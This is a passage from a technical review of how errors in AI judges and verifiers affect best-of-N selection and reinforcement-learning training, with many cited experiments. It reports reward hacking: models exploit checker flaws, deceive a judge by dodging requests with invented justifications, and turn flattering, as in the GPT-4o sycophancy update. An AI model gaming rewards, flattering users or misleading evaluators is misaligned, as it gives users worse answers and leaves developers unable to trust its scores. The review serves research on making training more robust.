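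The two papers reach different conclusions because a win rate ignores how much better one answer is than another. A masterpiece may be worth a hundred decent stories, but it counts as one win, just like a decent story that beats a poor one. In Huang and colleagues' theory, best-of-N does badly in cases involving rare answers of very high value, which hardly affect a win rate. For a chatbot whose users want the better of two replies, the win rate is a reasonable measure and the defence of best-of-N is convincing. It is less convincing for a publisher looking for one outstanding story, or for medical advice, where one very harmful answer can outweigh many small improvements.

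Neither theory guarantees much for judges as inaccurate as those for creative writing. If m is the share of pairs that the judge misranks, Sriraman and Block's bound on the loss in win rate includes a term proportional to N·m·log(1/m). The loss can't exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if this term is below 1. Even if the unknown constant is 1, a judge choosing among 16 answers would have to misrank fewer than about 1.5% of pairs, and the best judges on LitBench misrank about 20%. Selection can still work with such inaccurate judges, since the judge with normal errors misranks 25% of pairs and still gives a large improvement. But a developer can't tell from pairwise accuracy alone whether a judge is like that one or like the one that favors self-praising stories.

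### The shape of the curve

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-N to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They prove that true quality changes direction at most once as N grows: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. This would make the best N easy to find.

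However, the theorem fails without a further assumption. Suppose, for example, that quality is 0 for the lowest-scoring 90% of answers, 1 for the next 9.9%, and 0 for the top 0.1%, except for the top one in a million, which have quality 1. The average quality of the chosen answer is then 0.93 with 30 samples, 0.01 with 10,000 and nearly 1 with ten million. The theorem would hold if quality rose with the score up to some point and fell beyond it, as it plausibly does for many judges.

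Halder and Pehlevan, in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study a case simple enough to solve exactly. The generator is a statistical model that predicts a number, and the judge scores each prediction by a rule that may differ from the truth. If the rule is nearly right, the error keeps falling as the number of samples increases. If the rule is far off, there is a finite best number of samples, and drawing more can increase the error. The story-length example works in a similar way. Selection moves the winning story past the length readers want and towards the length the judge scores highest.

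If the judge's rule is exactly right, the squared error of the best of k predictions falls as 1/k², because the distance from a target to the closest of k random numbers is typically proportional to 1/k. Halder and Pehlevan observed the main patterns in experiments with language models as generator and judge, and found that extra samples help less on harder tasks.

### Tests with human readers

The theory doesn't establish how good real judges of writing are, so we need direct evidence from readers. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a judge on paragraphs written by a language model and edited by professional writers. The judge learned to prefer the edited version of each paragraph and to predict quality scores from 1 to 10.

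They then tested it on 100 short drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For each draft, a model trained on the professional edits wrote 20 revisions, and the researchers removed any that the judge scored below the draft. Nine professional writers ranked the results, with three writers assigned to each set of texts. Each set contained the original draft, one of the remaining revisions chosen at random, and the highest-scoring revision.

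The top-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26. With three texts, a rank of 1.58 means the top-scoring revision won about 71% of its comparisons with the other two. Most of the improvement came from selection, since a random revision ranked only slightly better than the draft. The comparison may understate the benefit of the judge, because the judge had already removed the lowest-scoring revisions before the random choice.

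The paper's best-known figures are 66% overall and 72.2% when two texts' scores differ by more than one point. According to the abstract, these are how often experts preferred the selected texts, but according to the introduction, they are how often the experts and the judge agreed on which text was better. The pairs apparently include the draft against the random revision, so 66% isn't how often the selected revision won. The judge's agreement with individual writers rose from 55% when the scores differed by at most half a point to 80% when they differed by more than three points. Its large score differences are therefore more trustworthy than its small ones, at least among 20 revisions.

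Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, tested selection among whole stories. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two people ranked all 16, and a third settled their disagreements. Several judges then each picked one story per premise, and the researchers compared the human ranks of their picks. The judge they had trained, StoryReward, picked a worse story than a rival judge did in fewer than 30% of cases. (Sometimes both picked the same one.)

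This shows that StoryReward is better than the other judges, but not how much selection improves the stories, since even the best judge may be only slightly better than a random choice. People had ranked all 16 stories, so comparing the average human rank of each judge's picks with 8.5, the average for a random pick, would show the improvement.

StoryReward may also give too much weight to uneven sentence lengths. The stories it picked mixed very short and very long sentences more than the stories that people preferred. Xia and colleagues suggest that the judge may have learned to treat this unevenness as a sign of quality because it is typical of the human-written stories in its training data. The preference may do little harm when the judge picks from 16 stories, but with thousands to pick from, it could favour stories whose sentence lengths vary wildly for no good reason.

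Agreement with professional writers on short revisions evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge can choose between stories. On Xia and colleagues' benchmark, which asks judges to find the best of four stories, the judge from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* was right 24.0% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The better version of StoryReward scored 75.0%. The comparison favours StoryReward, because the other judge had trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, and language models helped produce the benchmark's labels.

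Both tests with readers used small pools, and each used only one pool size, so neither can show where quality peaks or whether it falls as the pool grows. Even the LitBench judge's test on new stories, described in the previous section, had only 64 stories per prompt. Picking the best of 64 gives a KL divergence of 3.2 nats, compared with 10 nats in Gao and colleagues' largest experiment. Rare mistakes would also be very hard to detect in pools this small.

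A better test would use the same prompts with pools of, say, 1, 16, 100 and 1,000 stories, and ask readers to compare each winner with a random story. Readers would do the same work for every pool size, because they would never see the rest of the pool. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 65% to 60%, researchers would need about 1,500 independent comparisons at each size. With a different prompt for each comparison, the model would have to write 1.5 million stories for the pools of 1,000.

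## Training a model on the verdicts of an imperfect judge

When an imperfect judge replaces the answer key in STaR or in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), its mistakes change the model that writes the next batch of answers. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many batches, but mistakes accumulate if the model can learn to repeat them.

### How random errors scale the learning signal

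Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and its mistakes are otherwise random. A correct answer then earns t on average and a wrong one earns f. If the model solves a question with probability P, the average reward is f + JP, where J = t − f is Youden's J. GRPO, the usual RLVR algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves

correct answer: t − (f + JP) = J(1 − P)

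wrong answer: f − (f + JP) = −JP

A perfect verifier would give 1 − P and −P. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J without changing its direction, as long as J is positive.

Gupta and Joshi compare a rule-based checker with a model judge on MATH-500. J is about 0.90 (0.896 − 0) for the checker and about 0.50 (0.838 − 0.336) for the judge. If all the judge's errors were random, it would provide about half the signal of a perfect verifier.

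GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which further weakens the judge's training signal on hard questions. For a question the model solves 10% of the time, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is 94% of its ideal size with the rule-based checker but only 31% with the judge (for large groups). Most of the answers the judge accepts on such a question are wrong, and accepting them adds variation to the rewards that is unrelated to correctness.

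In STaR, the judge's errors let some wrong answers into the training set. Each round of filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which is about 2.5 for the judge. If the model learns to copy the accepted answers in their exact proportions, a solve rate of 20% rises to 38% after one round, 61% after two and 96% after five. Training can pass the precision ceiling of selection because it filters the new model's answers again in every round, while selection filters only once. This works only if the judge makes fresh mistakes each time, because a wrong answer that it always accepts stays in the training set every round.

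### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the share of wrong answers, b, changes during GRPO training. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, it follows

db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides what happens. If J is positive, the wrong answers gradually disappear. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, and the model gets worse until it is always wrong.

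To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the unit tests' verdicts. The table shows how many of 594 other problems the model then solved in one attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

| J | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
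| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

In theory, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, and noise only slows training. The experiment was too short to confirm this, since it ended after two passes through the problems with the noisier runs still behind. The prediction also changes if training includes a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. The model then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a smaller J leaves more wrong answers at that point. With a limited training budget or a KL penalty, random errors will therefore probably lower final accuracy.

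The two runs with a J of 0.3 suggest that wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections, plausibly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. At the model's initial solve rate, the formula gives a signal more than twice as strong when all the errors are wrong rejections, because the few remaining rewards all go to correct programs.

J doesn't fully predict how training turns out, even when errors are injected at random. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the verdicts on a random share of questions. With 40% reversed, which makes J 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when no verdicts were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

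### Reversed groups and a weak judge

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems from MBPP. Each program's reward was the share of its three unit tests that it passed, with a small penalty for bad formatting. At every training step, they selected groups of programs at random and reversed every test result in those groups.

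The average score on 90 other problems rose from 0.487 before training to 0.890 late in clean training. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the score was within one percentage point of the clean result. With 30% reversed it was 2.0 points lower, and with 40% or more it was much lower still. The true losses could be somewhat larger, because the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

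Reversing a group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, an advantage of A becomes (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A on average. The factor 1 − 2p equals J here. Reversing 30% of groups therefore reduces the average advantage to 40% of its original size without changing its sign.

Reversing the results of individual programs seems to do more harm than reversing those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean training. When a single program's results change, a wrong program can rank above correct ones in its group, and GRPO learns from those comparisons. Only two runs used individual reversals.

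Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test runs with a model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the tests that programs passed, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. These are single runs, but the fall looks more like overoptimisation than the effect of random errors, which shouldn't make a model get worse as training continues if J is positive.

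### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added specific errors to an exact checker for sums of three to six decimal numbers and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with the unaltered checker.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
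|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Slower, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects all correct answers in English | Much slower at first |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls below the clean result |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain harmless word | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing a word tied to a bad habit | Accuracy collapses |

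The models learned to avoid wrong rejections. For example, when the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned to add.

Wrong acceptances had the opposite effect. Suppose a model gets 20% of its sums right. Careful calculation earns an average reward of 0.2, while a phrase that the checker always accepts earns 1, so training favours the phrase. The phrase works on every question, so each reward strengthens the same habit. Once nearly every answer contains it, all the answers in a group pass, so the model has nothing left to learn from.

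Whether accuracy stalls or collapses depends on what else the model learns along with the habit. With the harmless word, OLMo kept calculating properly and just added the word. With the other word, it learned to write program code and make up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% respectively, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

Egashira and colleagues define a feature's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage that an exact checker would give to answers with that feature. In a group of eight with four correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If four answers have the feature and three of them are correct, its conditional advantage is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Rewarding a common feature usually made accuracy stall if its conditional advantage was positive, and made accuracy collapse if it was negative. Rare features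 with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because answers with them were usually wrong and there were few such answers to earn the undeserved reward.

A verifier's initial error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well training with it will work. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. It made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted near misses on both sides, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. One-sided rewards probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

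Models also learn to exploit such errors in real judges, which is called *reward hacking*. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs ended up as the same stock phrase, which the judge accepted. In another experiment, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty answers. With the fine-tuned judge in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the training reward diverged from true accuracy after about 450 steps.

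But a model has to find a judge's error before it can exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on MBPP's original unit tests, which accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these mistakes inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but didn't change accuracy on other problems or become more common over 800 steps. A plausible reason is that a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem seldom helps with the next, so the model had no general trick to learn.

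Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review of 58 studies that the harm from a judge's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. Their evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

The title of Plesner and colleagues' paper seems to contradict that of Zhu and Kang (2026), *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Zhu and Kang gave the checker wrong answer keys, taken from mistakes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had made on the same problems. Earlier researchers had reported that training on such keys worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were correct. After they removed those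 and trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9.0 points lower than with correct keys.

The studies tested different errors. Reversing verdicts at random each time doesn't consistently favor any particular answer, but a wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time. The checker then rejects every correct answer to that question and accepts a wrong one the model already tends to give, so J is negative for that question even if it is clearly positive for the whole data set. In line with this, the model earned much more reward from its own mistakes than from the correct keys, and with several attempts per problem it solved fewer problems than before training.

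The papers also conflict partly because they describe similar numbers differently. When half the keys were wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 was a little over three points lower than with clean data. Lv and colleagues lost 3.8 points by reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions, and took that as evidence of robustness. Both losses are small compared with the gains from training. A developer can tolerate a few wrong keys, but they are still worth fixing. Zhu and Kang found an average loss of 1.5 points across five benchmarks when 10% of the keys were wrong.

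Ordinary mistakes by human annotators can do more harm. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on corrected ones.

Using random numbers as answer keys hurt accuracy even more than using the model's own mistakes, leaving it below that of the untrained model. J would be close to zero here, so the theory predicts that accuracy would drift rather than fall. One possible reason for the fall is that GRPO gives a very large advantage to a lone pass, which would be about 3.9 for a single accidental match in the groups of 16 used in the experiment.

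Random rewards sometimes improve a model's accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which rewards unrelated to the answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that Qwen had already seen many of the test questions. An improvement on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from a noisy verifier.

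### Training on rubrics

For open-ended questions, many developers now give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each question. The judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This makes the judge's errors easier to inspect than when it gives a single overall score.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models marked the same answers but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit but all three panel members rejected.

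With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or mentioned something merely related. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes about one-seventh as often.

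Answer quality also declined on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the model trained with the weak judge improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

But the strong judge had a problem that more accurate marking couldn't solve, because the rubric favored answers the panel otherwise liked less. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 2.91 points less concise and 0.85 points less factually correct.

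The rubrics probably caused much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or long-winded. The model can therefore score higher by adding claims, including false ones, even if the judge marks every criterion correctly. The panel of language models may have its own biases, but it would be odd for the same three models to reverse their preference if the rubric captured how they judge answers.

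### Fooling the stronger judge

Researchers often check a trained model with a stronger judge than the one used in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that this check can fail too. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, then used those judges to provide the rewards for training other models on general requests.

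Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. After training, the two kinds agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed set of answers. But models rewarded by the immediate judges soon scored higher with those judges and lower with the gold judge, the familiar pattern of overoptimisation. Models rewarded by the reasoning judges reached very high scores with the gold judge as well.

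Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers and found that a model had learned to deceive the judge. It avoided the user's request and invented a justification for doing so. The gold judge accepted this, even though its instructions included a rule against answers designed to win high scores. GPT-4.1, the judge in the popular benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, also accepted it. On that benchmark, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models.

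A person reading a few of these answers would have noticed the problem immediately, but the gold judge couldn't detect it because the small judges had learned from its scores and reasoning and shared its weakness. Agreement between two language models is therefore weak evidence of quality when one of them supplied the training reward.

Favourable results in creative writing are hard to interpret. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to write long texts by rewarding them when a language-model judge preferred their text to a reference text. Each time a model won, its next text for that prompt was compared with a better reference. The judge agreed with people 75% of the time. A Qwen2.5-7B model's average score on three writing benchmarks rose from 82.2 to 84.5, and a Llama model's from 84.0 to 87.3. There was no collapse, but language models also scored the benchmarks,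 so the gains could partly reflect preferences shared by the training judge and the benchmark judges. Ratings by human readers who didn't know which model wrote each text would be much stronger evidence.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Direct feedback from people can also reward the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

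OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new signal had some value, since a thumbs-down usually points to a real problem, but users may well give flattery a thumbs-up.

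OpenAI's offline evaluations before launch missed the problem, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in live trials liked it, and OpenAI released it. Those trials measured much the same immediate approval as the new reward, so they were unlikely to reveal the reward's main weakness.

The episode is less conclusive than a controlled experiment because several things changed at once, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with and without the feedback reward. Still, OpenAI's explanation fits the theory well. Flattery works in almost any conversation and is easy for a model to produce, so it is the sort of error that training can amplify.

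### Rewards from the model's own votes

A developer with neither an answer key nor a judge can use the model's own majority vote as the key. The model answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. This can work at first because a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single answer.

The rewards can also be more accurate than the votes. Suppose that of 64 answers, 2 are correct, 10 share the same mistake and 52 have various other mistakes. The vote picks the shared mistake, but the 52 other wrong answers still correctly get no reward, so 81% of the rewards are right. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Training on the test questions in this way, without their answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to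 40.2%.

The method mostly reinforces the answer the model already gives most often. If the correct answer to a question has 40% of the votes and a wrong one has 30%, training pushes the correct answer towards 100%. If the shares are reversed, J is negative for that question and the model stops giving the correct answer. Average accuracy can still rise. In another study in the review, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, although their accuracy with one attempt stayed flat or rose.

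Over longer training, the model can learn to agree with itself even more easily by giving the same answer to every question. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that rewards based on the model's own outputs produce early gains followed by collapse, though small data sets can prevent the collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that on large data sets, all such rewards in that study led to collapse by about 1,000 steps. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

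### How the damage compares with best-of-N

If the judge overrates a type of answer that makes up one in 10,000 of a model's replies, best-of-16 can make it at most 16 times as common, or 0.16% of replies. Enough training updates can make it nearly all of the model's output, because each update makes the overrated answers more common in the next batch.

The damage from training can also spread to other tasks. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, training Llama-3.2-3B on noisy mathematics rewards lowered its score on a set of science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, so a developer can replace a bad judge and get better answers to the next question. After training, the developer also has to go back to an earlier copy of the model or train it again.

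The tendency to exploit tests can even pass from one model to another. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained six models on another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which exploited the tests. Two of the six then began exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

A judge's errors can do less harm in training than in selection. Gaps in MBPP's original tests limited the accuracy that selection could reach in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, but they didn't lower a model's accuracy on other problems when it trained on those tests. Random errors also limit selection more than training, because training can average them out over many updates.

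Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning are more alike when compared at the same proxy score, but in practice training can optimize much further against the judge's scores. If a model writes a particular answer once in a million attempts, best-of-N would need about a million samples per question to find it, while reinforcement learning can reach it through a series of small changes that the judge rewards at each step.

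## Getting more out of a noisy judge

Most open-ended work has no exact checker, so a developer has to use a judge that makes mistakes. The developer can improve the judge's verdicts or change how selection or training uses its scores.

### Judges that reason before they choose

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict can reread the instructions or check a claim. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which read a question and two answers and named the better one. On UltraFeedback, a collection of 61,000 preference pairs, the model agreed with the recorded preference 52.25% of the time when it answered directly. With reasoning and a majority vote over 32 attempts, agreement rose to 67.75%.

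They then trained the judge with a loop like STaR's, using the recorded preferences as the answer key. Fine-tuning only on rationales that led to the right verdict left accuracy unchanged at 67.4%. One likely reason is that a verdict has only two possible values, so by the rough estimate used earlier for GPT-J, nearly half of the accepted rationales would have come from lucky guesses. Accuracy rose to 73.9% when they used DPO to also learn from rationales that led to the wrong verdict.

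A Bradley–Terry judge trained on the same pairs was as accurate as the reasoning judge, at 73% to 74%. The reasoning judge did better on unfamiliar material. It scored 81.9% on RewardBench, a separate set of comparisons, while a judge trained to name the winner directly scored 78.9%. When the training pairs came from mathematics, code and logic, the Bradley–Terry judge did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions, while the reasoning judge scored 87.2%. This is encouraging for best-of-N, because hard selection picks answers unlike those in the judge's training data. But Mahan and colleagues measured only accuracy on pairs, and didn't use the judge to select answers or train a generator.

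They also tried the equivalent of STaR's rationalization, in which a model sees the right verdict and writes a justification for it. The resulting judge did as well as the DPO version on familiar pairs but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own criteria. For each question it writes a few principles for judging the answers, then a critique based on them, and finally a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. The quality of the principles matters. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with its own. Keeping only principles that had led to the right verdict raised this to 77.8%. This filtering requires the right verdict, which isn't available in real use, so DeepSeek trained the judge to write better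 principles.

The judge's training resembles the methods for mathematics. The judge makes several attempts at each comparison, and a program discards attempts that don't give the best answer the highest score and comparisons that the judge always gets right. The judge is fine-tuned on the remaining attempts, and GRPO then trains it further, with a reward of 1 for ranking the best answer first and −1 otherwise.

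DeepSeek-GRM can use more compute by judging the same answers repeatedly, shuffling their order and writing a new critique each time, then adding up the scores. This averages out some of the randomness and makes ties rarer, since 32 scores from 1 to 10 can total anywhere from 32 to 320. A second model rates the critiques so that the total can be based on the better ones. In a comparison that included models of up to 671 billion parameters, this extra sampling could improve the 27-billion-parameter judge more than increasing its size would. It takes considerable compute, because scoring 64 stories separately with 32 critiques each means writing 2,048 critiques.

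Reasoning can't correct a bias in the preferences that the judge learns from. It also doesn't help reliably with creative writing, since training a judge to reason lowered its accuracy on LitBench.

### When asking again helps

Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts helps with mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. But if the judge usually accepts a particular wrong answer, the vote makes accepting that answer even more likely.

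Iyengar gives the exact condition. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that one verdict accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that a majority of k verdicts accepts. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are proportional to T/F, so voting raises the precision ceiling only if

Tₖ/T₁ > Fₖ/F₁

In words, voting has to increase true acceptances by a larger factor than false ones.

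Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time. Of its wrong answers, 60% convince the judge three times out of four, and the rest do so one time in twenty, so a single verdict accepts 47% of wrong answers. With a majority vote over very many verdicts, the more convincing wrong answers always pass and the others never do, which raises false acceptances to 60%, a factor of 1.28. Voting then improves precision only if it raises the acceptance rate for correct answers by a larger factor. The table shows the precision ceiling for two kinds of judge.

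| How the judge treats correct answers | 1 verdict | 9 verdicts | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts 90% of them, never the other 10% | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| Accepts each one 60% of the time | 46% | 46% | 53% |

The first judge always gives the same verdict on a given correct answer, so voting only adds false acceptances. With enough votes, the second judge's true acceptances rise from 60% to 100%, a factor of 1.67, and the ceiling goes up. But nine verdicts hardly help, because an answer with a 60% chance of passing once has only a 73% chance of passing a majority vote of nine.

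Iyengar found real examples of both patterns using stored verdicts from eight language-model judges, with a judge chosen at random for each call. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine increased false acceptances by 5.2% and true ones by 2.6%. The whole system's success rate changed by −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On the science questions in GPQA, going from one call to nine cut false acceptances by 25% and increased true ones by 7%. The success rate rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 samples and 4.8 points with 64.

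### Judges that share their mistakes

Using different models as judges should make their errors more independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people.

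If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges carried 9/4.13, or about 2.2, effective votes. Five judges already provided nearly 2, and at this correlation even an unlimited panel would have only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9% of the time.

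The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. On two similar data sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. The judges' combined votes were also worth about two independent votes when they chose between answers on RewardBench, so the problem isn't limited to sentence pairs.

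A panel can still be a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which judge is best. On the main data set, the nine judges averaged about 67.5%, and the panel beat that average by more than four points. But a developer with enough labelled examples to identify the best judge may do better using that judge alone, at a ninth of the cost.

### Selecting less hard

When a judge's highest scores are unreliable, the simplest remedy is to draw fewer answers. *Soft best-of-N* is an alternative that draws N answers but doesn't always return the top one. It picks answer i, with score rᵢ, with probability

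e^(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λrⱼ)

where λ controls how strongly the scores matter. For three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a λ of 1 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and a λ of 3 gives the top answer 95%. At zero the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing λ or N. It needs a sample of answers with both the judge's scores and true quality ratings. The true ratings could come from people or from a better but more expensive judge. HedgeTune first replaces the judge's scores with percentile ranks, so that one enormous score can't dominate. It then finds the point where selecting slightly more strongly for high scores stops improving true quality. For soft best-of-N, this is the λ at which the judge's ranks and true quality are uncorrelated among the selected answers.

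They tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a proxy score that matched true quality except among the top few percent of answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. When the top 5% were misjudged this way, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N from about 50 samples onwards. In a more realistic test, they trained small judges on preferences from a larger one after adding 25% label noise. Tuned soft selection reached the peak in quality and avoided the later decline. When a judge's scores always conflicted with true quality, the best λ was zero, which meant the scores had no effect on selection.

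A smaller N would probably have achieved much of this gain with less compute. With a large pool and percentile ranks, soft selection with a λ of 20 makes any type of answer at most about 20 times as common, just as best-of-20 does. The average percentile of the chosen answer is also almost the same, at 95.0 for soft selection and 95.2 for best-of-20. Soft selection is more useful when the answers already exist, or when the developer wants to adjust the strength of selection without sampling again.

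### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Drawing fewer answers limits the harm from every kind of overrated answer, but it also misses some good ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that look unlike the generator's usual output, on the assumption that the judge is less reliable on such answers.

Their method trains a small network to predict the judge's internal representation of an answer, using ordinary answers from the generator. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for strange ones, so its error can serve as a warning. The system returns the answer with the highest adjusted score:

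judge's score − λ · (prediction error)²

The training needs questions but no human ratings, and calculating the penalty costs about as much as running the judge.

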